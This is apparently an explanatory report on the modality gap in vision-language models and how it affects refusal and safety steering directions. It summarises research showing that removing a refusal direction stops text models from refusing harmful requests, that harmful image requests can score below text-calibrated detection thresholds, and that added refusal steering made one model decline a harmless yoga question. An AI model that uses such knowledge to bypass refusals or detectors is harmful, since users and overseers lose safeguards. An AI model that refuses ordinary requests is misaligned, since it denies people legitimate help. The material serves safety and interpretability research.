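# The modality gap and safety steering directions in vision-language models

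## Background: joint embeddings, vision-language models and steering directions

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes images and text, such as a photograph and a question about it, and replies in text. Most combine a language model, first trained on text alone, with an image-processing network that developers attached later. Developers also train the language model to refuse harmful requests, mostly using text.

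In many language models, the vectors computed while producing an answer shift in a consistent direction when a request is harmful or the model is about to refuse. Adding a vector that points in this direction makes refusal more likely. Researchers usually find such directions by comparing text prompts. However, a model that also accepts images tends to represent an image and a text with the same content by vectors that lie some distance apart. Researchers call this separation the modality gap, where a modality is a type of input such as text, images or speech. They disagree about whether the gap weakens refusal and whether directions found on text still work on image inputs.

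### Embeddings and contrastive training

An embedding is a vector, that is, a list of numbers (usually some hundreds or thousands of them), that a neural network produces for an input such as a word, a sentence or an image. Related inputs get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how similar the directions are:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors $u$ and $v$ is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on their lengths. If both vectors have length 1, their cosine similarity equals the dot product $u\cdot v$, and the squared distance between them is $2(1-\cos(u,v))$, so higher similarity means shorter distance.

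An encoder is a network that turns inputs into embeddings. An image encoder and a text encoder can share an output space, which lets a user compare a photograph directly with a caption. The best-known example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. Each step of its contrastive training takes a batch of N matching image-text pairs, scores all N × N ways of pairing an image with a text, and adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score as more similar than the N² − N mismatched ones. CLIP's batches had 32,768 pairs, so each step included more than a billion mismatches.

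Write $x_i$ for the embedding of the i-th image and $y_i$ for the embedding of its text, both of length 1. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then

$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image i out of all the texts in the batch, and the right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for text i. The temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to small differences in similarity. In CLIP, it ended up at 1/100, according to *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022). At that setting, a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another caption's gets about 148 times as much weight.

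The loss depends only on the differences between the similarities. If every image-text similarity in the batch falls by 0.3, a common factor cancels from each fraction and the loss stays the same. So the formula only requires a photograph to be closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and doesn't by itself force the two to be close together.

Many newer systems use SigLIP, an image-text encoder. *Firebolt-VL* (2026) describes SigLIP as replacing these fractions with a sigmoid loss, which scores each pairing separately as a match or a mismatch. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), the nine highest-scoring combinations of encoder and language model all used SigLIP's second version, SigLIP 2.

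### From a photograph and a question to the first output token

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them. Names for these parts vary. This report calls them the vision encoder, the backbone (the language model) and the connector (also called the "projector", "adapter" or "merger").

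Suppose a user shows Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a street photograph and asks, "How many bicycles are there?" *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for how the model processes the photograph. The vision encoder, a SigLIP network with about 417 million parameters, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into a 64 × 64 grid of patches and computes a vector for each of the 4,096 patches. Averaging the vectors of neighbouring patches reduces them to a 16 × 16 grid of 256 vectors. The connector, here a single linear map, converts each of these to the vector width the backbone uses, and the resulting vectors are called visual tokens.

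The software cuts the question into text tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the backbone looks up a learned embedding for each one. The visual tokens go into the prompt next to the text tokens, and the backbone processes both kinds in the same way. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same approach in Qwen2.5-VL, a model from Alibaba, where the patch vectors enter the context "like the embedding of any other token". In the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the sequence then passes through 34 layers. The backbone converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and outputs one of the likely ones, perhaps "Three". It appends that token to the sequence and repeats the process for the next.

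Much safety research uses LLaVA, an open model with a simpler version of this design. In *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), Liu, Li and colleagues joined CLIP's image encoder to the chat model Vicuna through one trainable matrix $W$, so that $H_v = W Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the encoder's features and $H_v$ the visual tokens. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, with the encoder and Vicuna frozen. They then trained the matrix and Vicuna together, using 158,000 image-instruction examples for the chatbot version. In the later LLaVA-1.5, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024), the encoder yields 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the connector turns them into 576 vectors of 5,120.

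The features in $Z_v$ come from the grid of patches, just before or just after the encoder's last layer. CLIP's image embedding comes a step later, after a linear projection into the space that images share with text, and LLaVA skips that step. So LLaVA's backbone never receives the vectors that researchers use to compare images with captions in CLIP, although the same network computes those vectors and the features in $Z_v$. One of the models in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) also takes its features from just before the encoder's last layer.

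Recent models keep the three parts but connect them in more complex ways. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a connector that uses a two-layer network to merge each 2 × 2 block of features into one visual token. The model also takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the backbone's first three layers. Its developers first trained the connector alone, then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens, so the backbone is no longer quite the text model it started as. Another family of models has no separate encoder or connector. *Mind the Gap No More* (2026) describes models that convert images into tokens from the same vocabulary as text and look up both in one embedding table.

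These procedures mostly lack safety training with images. Harmful multimodal examples are hard to collect, so vision-language models typically inherit their refusals from the backbone, as D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini point out in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026).

### Activations, directions and steering

The backbone has a vector for every token position, called the activation at that position and layer. Each layer updates this vector by adding two terms to it. The first is an attention term, which brings in information from the same position and earlier ones. The second is the output of a small network that works on each position separately.

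Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last input position can draw on the whole input, including the photograph and the full question. The model also computes the first output token at that position. Chat models wrap the user's words in a template, so the last input token is usually part of a marker that opens the model's turn rather than a word of the question. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, treat the activation immediately before the reply as the model's "decision state". Below, $h^{\ell}(t)$ is the activation at the last input token, at layer ℓ, for input t.

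A common hypothesis holds that language models represent many concepts as directions in the space of activations. To find one, researchers usually take a difference in means. They collect a set A of inputs that have some property and a set B of inputs that lack it, and subtract the average activations:

$$v^{\ell}=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}h^{\ell}(t)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{t\in B}h^{\ell}(t)$$

If activations had only two coordinates, and averaged (2, 5) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones, v would be (0, 4). The subtraction removes whatever the two sets have in common. This makes the method fairly robust, and it needs little compute, but v also includes any accidental difference between the sets, such as length or topic.

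With v in hand, researchers can measure how far a new activation extends along it and treat the result as a score for the property. They can also intervene, by adding the vector while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

A vector used like this is called a steering vector. α sets the steering strength, and a negative α reverses the direction. Suitable values depend heavily on the model. With directions scaled to length 1, Joad and colleagues used an α of 100 to induce refusals in Gemma 2 9B and 2.5 in Llama 3 8B.

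Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied these ideas to 13 open, text-only chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that governs refusal. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For instance, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

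Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several independent directions that each mediate refusal, as reported in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Joad and colleagues computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts, ranging from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer, and found typical cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Yet steering along any of these directions raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in nearly the same proportion. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. A single vector can therefore still be used to change how often a text model refuses, but that does not mean the model contains only one such direction.

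A safety direction is the difference in means between harmful and harmless inputs, while a refusal direction is the difference in means between inputs the model refuses and inputs it answers. The two are easy to confuse on text because chat models refuse most harmful requests, and researchers use the names loosely. Arditi and colleagues took the difference in means between harmful and harmless instructions and called it a refusal direction. D'Incà and colleagues also checked how the model had responded before averaging.

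Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that at the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, and at the last token of the whole prompt, they cluster by whether the model refuses. When they appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from no to yes, while steering along the refusal direction generally did not.

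Papers also differ in the sign of their steering directions. Arditi and colleagues subtract the harmless average from the harmful one, so their direction points from harmless to harmful. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, subtract in the opposite order.

### Two separations with one name

The term "modality gap" comes from work on contrastive encoders. Liang and colleagues showed that CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of their shared space. The embeddings lie on a sphere of radius 1, and the image and text averages are 0.82 apart. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (Sharma and Saxena, 2026) finds a similar separation in SigLIP encoders. In this report, "encoder gap" refers to this kind of separation.

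The activation gap is the separation, inside the backbone, between activations for inputs that include an image and activations for text-only inputs. Zou and colleagues measured it by pairing each request that included an image with a version that replaced the image with a caption, so that the two had roughly the same content. In the open vision-language models LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, the last-token activations of the two groups formed distinct clusters. The image-induced shift is the change in a single input's activation when an image is added or replaces text.

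Different gaps are easily confused because papers use "modality gap" for several quantities. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) use it for the separate regions of the joint embedding space, the position of visual tokens as they enter the backbone, and the late stage at which the backbone makes use of them. In *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) measure the distance between image tokens and text tokens across the backbone's layers, which need not match the difference between whole inputs at the last position. *TokenSwap* (2026) uses the term for a non-geometric quantity, the accuracy a model loses when pictures replace some of the words in a question. A result about one of these quantities doesn't automatically carry over to the others. For example, the encoder gap is measured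 between joint embeddings that LLaVA's backbone never receives, while safety and refusal directions lie in the backbone's activations.

The activation gap complicates safety steering because a direction v computed from text prompts may not represent the same thing when the input contains an image. The activation for a request with a photograph lies in a different region of the space from the text activations used to compute v. The photograph may have moved it along v for reasons unrelated to harm, so a harmless holiday picture could score like a dangerous request, or a dangerous request like a harmless one. Adding v could also have unintended effects, because later layers respond to the whole activation, and the same added vector can have a different effect from a different starting point.

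## How far apart image and text embeddings lie, and why

The encoder gap of 0.82 that Liang and colleagues found in CLIP is the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding, known as the centroids:

$$\|\Delta\|=\left\|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i\right\|$$

The distance between image and text embeddings was computed from 5,000 image-caption pairs in MS COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. For scale, two points on a sphere of radius 1 are at most 2 apart, and two unit vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart. The same separation appeared in contrastive models for video, medical images and amino-acid sequences.

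Centroid distance is easy to compute but crude. In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) note that it ignores whether matching pairs lie close together, and that the same distance means less when a model's embeddings spread over the whole sphere than when they occupy a small part of it. They prefer a relative measure that compares the distance between matching pairs with typical distances within each modality. Another approach is to train a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. An accuracy of 50% means the two sets overlap, and 100% means a flat boundary separates them completely. Sharma and Saxena note that centroid distance reflects only the averages, while separability also depends on the shape and spread of each cluster. Two thin clusters can have almost the same average and still be perfectly separable.

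### Narrow cones before training

Liang and colleagues trace part of the gap to the state of the encoders before any training. They took 5,000 embeddings from each of three trained networks and computed the cosine similarity of every pair. The average was 0.56 for an image classifier, 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder, and every pair had a positive similarity. Random directions in 512 dimensions have similarities near 0, so these embeddings occupy a tiny part of the unit sphere, a pattern called the cone effect.

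The cones exist before training. In a randomly initialised image network, the average similarity was 0.99, and cones appeared even when the inputs were random noise. The nonlinear functions between layers seem to cause the cones, since networks without these functions showed little of the effect. Liang and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a wide random layer followed by ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) very probably makes two vectors more similar. Each random initialisation gives a different cone. When 25 differently initialised copies of one model were given the same data, their embeddings formed distinct clusters. Two encoders' embeddings are therefore separate before training, even if the encoders process the same kind of input.

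Less varied data makes the cones narrower. In *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision–Language Embeddings*, Restrepo, Martins and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the average embedding, R, which is 1 if all embeddings point the same way and near 0 if they spread evenly. CLIP's image embeddings had an R of 0.92 to 0.99 on four medical datasets and 0.65 to 0.86 on four non-medical ones. The square of R is approximately the average cosine similarity between embeddings, so chest X-rays, with an R of 0.97, had an average similarity of about 0.94.

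On one set of retinal photographs, medical training widened the image cone, with R falling from 0.98 in SigLIP to 0.73 in MedSigLIP, a medical version. The text cone didn't widen (R was 0.96 and 0.98), but the distance between the modalities was smaller in the medically trained models on all eight datasets. Because this difference depends on the training data, random initialisation can't explain it.

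### What the contrastive loss does to the gap

To see whether training would close the initial gap, Liang and colleagues moved CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other, rescaled them to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At CLIP's temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest at the original distance of 0.82 and rose as the gap narrowed. This increase gradually disappeared at higher temperatures. Likewise, fine-tuning at temperatures of 1/10 and 1 greatly reduced or closed the gap, while fine-tuning at low temperatures did not.

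They then reproduced the barrier with six artificial image-text pairs on a three-dimensional sphere. In two of the pairs, each image lay closer to the other's text than to its own. When they removed this mismatch, the barrier vanished.

They also trained CLIP models from scratch on COCO. With random initialisation, the distance between image and text embeddings grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. When they first rotated the text embeddings to overlap with the image embeddings, it grew from 0.04 to 0.75. Training therefore created a gap even when there was almost none at the start, but the final gap was just over half as large as the usual one.

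Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, removed more of the suspected causes. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, used two identical copies of an image as each matching pair, and shifted one encoder's embeddings to overlap with the other's at the start. There was now only one modality, no mismatched data and no initial gap. They trained on 2,048 images for 1,200 epochs (passes through the data), until the loss reached zero. A linear classifier identified which encoder had produced an embedding with 50% accuracy (chance) before training and 100% after. They conclude that the loss itself creates the separation, and propose the name "contrastive gap".

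The separation was complete but small, with the centroid distance rising only from 0.00 to 0.06. That figure is a squared distance, so it would be about 0.24 on Liang and colleagues' scale, less than a third of CLIP's gap. The experiment therefore shows that contrastive training can separate two encoders without any difference in data, but not that this accounts for most of the gap in CLIP.

The gap also grew with the number of embedding dimensions. With three-dimensional embeddings of real images and captions, it closed during training. When Fahim and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with the ordinary loss, the centroid distance was 0.10 in 32 dimensions, 0.31 in 64 and 0.66 in 128. They attribute the gap to embeddings that fill too little of the available space. Adding loss terms that spread the embeddings out and pull matching pairs together reduced the 128-dimensional gap to 0.08.

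### Why a low temperature matters

In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (July 2026), Mager, Nassar and Hansen isolated the role of temperature by training two image encoders on differently distorted copies of handwritten digits. The encoders started with identical weights but could change independently. At a temperature of 0.01, the final centroid distance was 0.75 and a classifier always correctly identified which encoder had produced an embedding. At 0.09, the distance was 0.07, and around that temperature the classifier's accuracy fell steeply towards 50%.

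Their explanation starts from the loss for a single image. Write $a_{ij}$ for the similarity between image i and caption j, so that $a_{ii}$ is the similarity to the correct caption. As the temperature approaches zero, the largest term dominates the sum in the loss, which becomes approximately

$$\mathcal{L}_i\approx\frac{\max_j a_{ij}-a_{ii}}{\tau}$$

The formula equals zero if the correct caption always scores highest. Perfectly aligned embeddings then reach this minimum, so the formula does not require a modality gap.

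Suppose the encoders can't avoid some errors. If a wrong caption scores 0.32 and the correct one 0.30, the formula gives a loss of 2 at a temperature of 0.01. If training can't fix the ranking, it can still halve the loss by moving all the similarities halfway towards their average, which halves the difference between them. As the similarities become nearly equal, the captions end up at about the same distance from the image. Training also still pushes the correct similarities up and the wrong ones down, so their average ends up between 0 and 1. The captions then form a tight cluster some distance from the image, which is the gap.

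The argument assumes a very low temperature and errors that further training can't remove. Under those assumptions, training can lower the loss in a way that leads to a gap. The argument doesn't predict the gap's size or prove that training must lower the loss this way, but in the digit experiment a gap appeared at the temperatures where the argument applies.

Mager and colleagues also tried to reduce the gap by replacing some of the mismatched image-text pairs with image-image and text-text pairs. The standard loss pushes images away from the wrong texts but not from other images, so it can separate mismatched pairs by moving the two modalities apart. The new pairs remove this shortcut. After fine-tuning CLIP on COCO, the centroid distance was 0.88 with the standard loss, 0.12 with a mixing ratio of 1%, and 0.05 with a ratio of 50%.

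### What captions leave out

Encoders make many unavoidable errors on ordinary training data. A caption might mention a dog but omit the sofa, the lighting and the colour of the wall. The image encoder can't infer from the image which details the caption includes, so it can't match the caption's embedding exactly. Schrodi and colleagues call this information imbalance and consider it the main cause of the gap. Once matching pairs are as close as the missing information allows, training can reduce the loss further only by pushing mismatched pairs apart. Each of those pairs is an image and a text, so this separates the modalities.

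They tested the idea with images of digits that varied in five attributes, such as colour and thickness. They kept the images the same and varied how many attributes the captions mentioned, from one to all five. The gap was smaller when the captions mentioned more attributes, and with all five mentioned, training closed even a gap that was large at the start. On real photographs from the web, they deleted half or three quarters of each caption, and the gap grew with the amount deleted.

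The temperature also affects the gap. A model that can't identify the right caption should give less confident probabilities, which it can do either by raising the temperature or by making its similarity scores more alike. Schrodi and colleagues took a model trained on full captions and fine-tuned it on captions with three quarters of the text removed. The gap grew considerably more when they froze the temperature than when training could adjust it.

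Evidence from larger models is weaker. In every comparison by Schrodi and colleagues, filtering poorly matched pairs out of web data narrowed the gap. At a medium scale, one filter reduced the centroid distance from 0.77 to 0.48, but at the largest scale the same filter reduced it only from 0.88 to 0.85. Filtering also changes the amount and type of data, so having fewer incomplete captions may not be the whole reason the gap narrowed.

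### Which explanations fit together

The explanations from Liang and colleagues (mismatched pairs), Mager and colleagues (unavoidable errors) and Schrodi and colleagues (incomplete captions) are largely compatible. Each involves pairs that the encoders can't match perfectly, and at a low temperature the resulting errors produce a large loss. This would also explain why Fahim and colleagues found such a small centroid distance when the paired images were identical and the loss reached zero.

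Researchers disagree more sharply about what would happen with perfect data. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, prove that embeddings at the minimum of the loss have no gap, even if each modality is confined to a cone. In their analysis, a gap remains only under dimension collapse, where images and texts each lie in a lower-dimensional part of the space. If these parts are two different hyperplanes, the gap shrinks to the smallest angle allowed between them. They conclude that dimension collapse, rather than the cone effect, is the cause of the gap.

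Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by analysing the path of training instead of its ideal endpoint. They assume that image and text embeddings start as two tight clusters far apart, as they found in 50 random initialisations of CLIP. Early training flattens each cluster along the line between the centroids. Once all images share one coordinate on that line and all texts share another, the attraction between matching pairs and the repulsion between mismatched pairs can cancel in that direction. Training then aligns the embeddings in all other directions and leaves the gap in place.

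The cancellation requires balanced matching, in which the probabilities assigned to each caption across all the images also add up to 1. In the simulation, this was approximately true late in training but not at the start. The simulation also moved the points directly, whereas real training changes an encoder's weights.

The two proofs don't contradict each other, because training can stop at a solution with almost zero loss that is not the exact minimum. The causal claims do conflict, because Chowers and colleagues obtained a gap from clusters that initially had equal spread in every direction, which shows that a gap can form without prior dimension collapse. Their analysis also suggests that some of the collapse results from training with a gap rather than causing the gap.

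Training may also end before the gap has had time to close. *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning* (2024) proves that a learnable temperature makes the gap close slowly, assuming that matching pairs keep a positive margin over mismatched ones. In a test on 2,048 pairs, the gap kept shrinking slowly over 10,000 training steps.

The cone effect is therefore a poor explanation on its own, since gaps appear without an initial separation and medical training reduces them. But Liang and colleagues' comparison of starting positions suggests that initialisation may still contribute. The cause of large gaps with the best experimental support is low temperature combined with imperfectly matched pairs. It is unclear whether perfect pairs would remove the gap. It closed in Schrodi and colleagues' trained encoders, but in Fahim and colleagues' experiment a small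 gap remained and image and text embeddings could still be separated. In Chowers and colleagues' theory, the gap persists even with perfect pairs.

### Differences beyond the average

Audio-text models also have a gap, and it shows why the distance between the two modalities' averages doesn't fully describe a gap. In *COMET*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied CLAP, a family of models trained contrastively on sounds and their descriptions. After subtracting each modality's average, they looked for pairs of directions, one for text and one for audio, along which matching embeddings varied together most strongly.

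About 100 of the 1,024 pairs of directions carried nearly all the useful similarity. Corresponding directions contributed 0.1937 to the average similarity of a matching pair, and the top 100 accounted for 0.1931 of that. The other 924 also held a substantial part of the embeddings. For text, the average length of the embedding was 0.77 within the top 100 directions and 0.34 within the rest, and for audio it was 0.78 and 0.30. Zhu and colleagues regard this poorly aligned remainder as another source of the gap, one that subtracting the averages does not affect.

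Searches using only the 100 shared dimensions worked about as well as searches using all 1,024. On one test set, the correct sound was among the top ten results for 54.1% of text queries, compared with 52.2% with all 1,024. But on another set, the top result was a correct description for only 36.9% of sounds, down from 40.7%.

### Accuracy and fairness when the gap changes

These results concern encoders used on their own and don't establish whether the gap reaches a backbone. Liang and colleagues shifted CLIP's embeddings along the line between the image and text centroids, then measured its accuracy at classifying images by comparing them with text labels. Widening the gap raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, from 90.1% to 90.8%. Narrowing it raised accuracy on satellite images from 54.1% to 56.5%. Gains on three other datasets were below one percentage point. Whether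 widening or narrowing worked better varied by dataset, and they reported the best setting for each, which favours finding an improvement.

To test fairness, they had CLIP classify 10,954 photographs of faces using labels that included crime-related and non-human ones. Increasing the gap from 0.82 to 0.97 reduced the share of offensive labels for every racial group in the dataset, for example from 15.7% to 13.7% for White faces and from 6.3% to 5.2% for Middle Eastern ones. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0008. However, a larger gap was not always fairer, because too small a gap increased crime-related labels but too large a gap increased non-human ones.

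Comparisons between models don't establish whether a smaller gap improves performance. Across 98 contrastive models, Schrodi and colleagues found that those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better, but performance was more strongly related to model size and embedding size. Among models trained on the same data, those with smaller gaps tended to perform better in most comparisons, though the relationship was usually not statistically significant.

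How the gap is reduced matters more for accuracy than its final size. When Mager and colleagues closed it by raising the temperature to 0.70, accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification benchmark, dropped from 51.9% to 15.5%. Their 1% mixing method removed most of the gap and raised accuracy to 54.0%, while 50% mixing closed it further and lowered accuracy to 46.3%. The reason, according to *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026), is that classification depends on which label scores highest for an image, and bringing the average image and text embeddings together can change the order of the scores.

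Chowers and colleagues avoided this by shifting the text embeddings only at right angles to the directions in which they vary. This changes an image's distance to every label equally, so the ranking of the labels and the accuracy stayed the same. After the shift brought the texts closer to the images, random noise in the embeddings also changed fewer answers.

Restrepo and colleagues fed image and text embeddings together into a linear classifier. Closing part of the gap consistently improved its results, but closing all of it sometimes made them slightly worse, particularly for medically trained models on retinal photographs. A linear classifier can compensate for a constant shift by itself, so the improvement probably came from rescaling the shifted embeddings to length 1 or from making the classifier easier to train.

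## What a constant offset does to a linear direction

The simplest model of a gap is a constant offset, in which every image vector equals the vector of a text with the same content, shifted by the same fixed vector g. Real gaps are more complicated, but this model shows which parts of a gap can disturb a linear direction. It applies to both embeddings and activations.

Let y be the text vector, x = y + g the matching image vector, and w a direction of length 1. The image's score along w is

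$$w\cdot x=w\cdot(y+g)=w\cdot y+w\cdot g$$

The last term doesn't contain y, so it is the same for every input. If g is at right angles to w, the term is zero, and images get the same scores as matching texts however large the gap is. Otherwise, every image score shifts by the same amount, which leaves the order of the images and the difference between the harmful and harmless averages unchanged. But a threshold chosen on text will be off by that amount for images.

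The offset g moves scores by its length times the cosine of its angle with w. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, positive or negative. An offset unrelated to w therefore matters little unless it is very long. At a length of 50, it would typically move scores by about 0.8.

The offset also cancels from a difference in means, as long as both sets of inputs use the same modality. A safety direction computed from images would then equal the one computed from text. If the harmful set contains images and the harmless set is text only, the offset remains and the difference is v + g instead of v, so the resulting direction partly detects whether the input contains an image.

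### Four cases

In the earlier two-coordinate example, harmful texts averaged (2, 5) and harmless texts (2, 1). The safety direction, scaled to length 1, is w = (0, 1), which points from harmless to harmful. Along w, harmful texts score 5 on average and harmless texts score 1, so a sensible threshold is 3. Re-centring subtracts the average text vector, (2, 3), from every text and the average image vector from every image, which moves the threshold to 0.

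| Case | Harmful average | Harmless average | Scores along w | Scores after re-centring | Does re-centring repair it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, for comparison | (2, 5) | (2, 1) | 5 and 1 | 2 and −2 | – |
| Images: orthogonal offset | (8, 5) | (8, 1) | 5 and 1 | 2 and −2 | Nothing to repair |
| Images: offset partly along w | (8, 2) | (8, −2) | 2 and −2 | 2 and −2 | Yes |
| Images: weaker contrast | (8, 3.5) | (8, 2.5) | 3.5 and 2.5 | 0.5 and −0.5 | No |
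| Images: rotated direction | (10, 3) | (6, 3) | 3 and 3 | 0 and 0 | No |

If the offset lies partly along w, harmful image requests score 2 on average, so a detector calibrated on text would miss most of them. Re-centring restores the text scores exactly.

With a weaker contrast, the threshold is in the right place but the two groups are too close together. If individual scores are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 1, the detector misclassifies about 2% of texts and 31% of images, and re-centring doesn't change either figure.

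In the rotated case, harmful and harmless images are as far apart as the texts, but they differ along the other coordinate, so projecting onto w doesn't separate them. A direction computed from images would. A smaller rotation, of 60 degrees, would leave half the contrast along w, so a researcher can't tell from scores alone whether the contrast is partly rotated or just weaker. To distinguish the two, the researcher has to compute a direction from image inputs and compare it with w.

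Some evidence suggests that real embeddings have the problems that re-centring can't repair. In a small case study with a contrastive model, Gu, Clark and Kembhavi (2022, *I can't believe there's no images!*) changed the subject of captions and images, for example from a dog to a cat. The text vectors moved in a fairly consistent direction, but the image vectors moved erratically.

In *The Geometry of Compromise*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) re-centred CLIP embeddings, which cut the centroid distance from 0.686 to 0.020. They also measured a "distribution gap", the average cosine distance between matching image-caption pairs after centring, which stayed at 0.685. This measure already includes centring, so re-centring the embeddings could hardly have changed it. Its size is more informative, because it means that matching pairs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.32 even with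 the averages removed.

Re-centring also depends on which inputs go into the average. *TextME* (2026) describes training networks on re-centred text embeddings and then applying them to re-centred embeddings of other modalities, with averages computed from unpaired samples. *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* (2025) uses separate averages for search queries and text documents, because queries are short and often phrased as questions. One dataset had such short queries that it needed its own average.

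For a safety direction, the mix of harmful and harmless inputs used to compute the average also matters. In the case where the offset lies partly along w, suppose a researcher computes the image average from harmless images only. Harmless images then score 0 on average, which is the threshold, so the detector flags about half of them.

### Reading a direction and steering along it

An offset affects reading, which means scoring an activation h along w, differently from steering, which means changing h.

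Adding αw changes a text and an image by the same amount, whatever the offset, so the added vector needs no re-centring. But if the offset lies partly along w, the two start from different scores. Adding 4w moves the average harmless text from 1 to 5 and the average harmless image from −2 to 2, which are the harmful averages for their modalities. Whether the model then treats the two alike depends on whether its later layers respond to the score itself or to the score relative to other images.

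Other interventions use the current activation to decide how much to change, and these can depend on the offset:

- A gated intervention adds the vector only when the score passes a threshold. If the threshold is 3 and harmful images average 2, it will rarely act on images.
- An intervention can multiply the vector by the score. Its strength then includes w·g, which has nothing to do with the content of the request.
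- An intervention can replace the score with a fixed value. The offset then determines how far each activation moves, though not the score it ends up with.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, analyse the last type for text-only models. Setting the score to zero assumes that zero means the behaviour is absent, but typical activations lie far from the origin and a model rarely has "none" of a behaviour. They therefore measure from a reference point $h_0$, the average activation for inputs without the behaviour:

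$$h'=h-(w\cdot h)\,w+(w\cdot h_0)\,w+\alpha r$$

Here r is the difference in means, and w is r scaled to length 1. The formula replaces the current score with the reference score, then adds α times r. An α of 0 gives the average score without the behaviour, and an α of 1 gives the average score with it.

For image inputs, $h_0$ can come from either texts or images. If the property is harm in the example where the offset lies partly along $w$, a text reference would set a harmless image's value along $w$ to 1, and an image reference would set it to −2. Using an image reference amounts to re-centring.

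Even an orthogonal offset affects steering if the steering strength depends on the activation's length. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the length of the added vector to a fraction of the activation's length, so that strength settings are comparable across layers and models. In the orthogonal case above, the average harmful text has a length of 5.4 and the average harmful image has a length of 9.4. The vector added to the image would be 1.75 times as long, although both score 5 along w.

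### Later layers rescale the activation

The claim that a fixed addition doesn't depend on the offset holds only at the layer where the addition takes place. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all normalise the activation before each attention step and each feed-forward step, as *Angular Steering* (2025) points out. They use a function called RMSNorm, which (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero) is

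$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2/d}}$$

where d is the number of coordinates and γ holds a learned multiplier for each coordinate. Dividing by the length means that these steps receive only the direction of h. A long offset takes up more of that direction and leaves less for everything else.

Adding 4w turns the average harmless text, (2, 1), by 42 degrees, but it turns the average harmless image in the orthogonal case, (8, 1), by only 25 degrees. The offset weakens the steering that later layers receive even though it has no component along w.

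Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, give evidence that models encode concepts mainly in the direction of an activation, not its length. In seven text models, linear classifiers recognised concepts such as sentiment and toxicity about as well from activations scaled to length 1 as from the originals. Classifiers that used only the length did little better than chance. They also note that the angle produced by adding a fixed vector depends on the activation's original length and its alignment with that vector.

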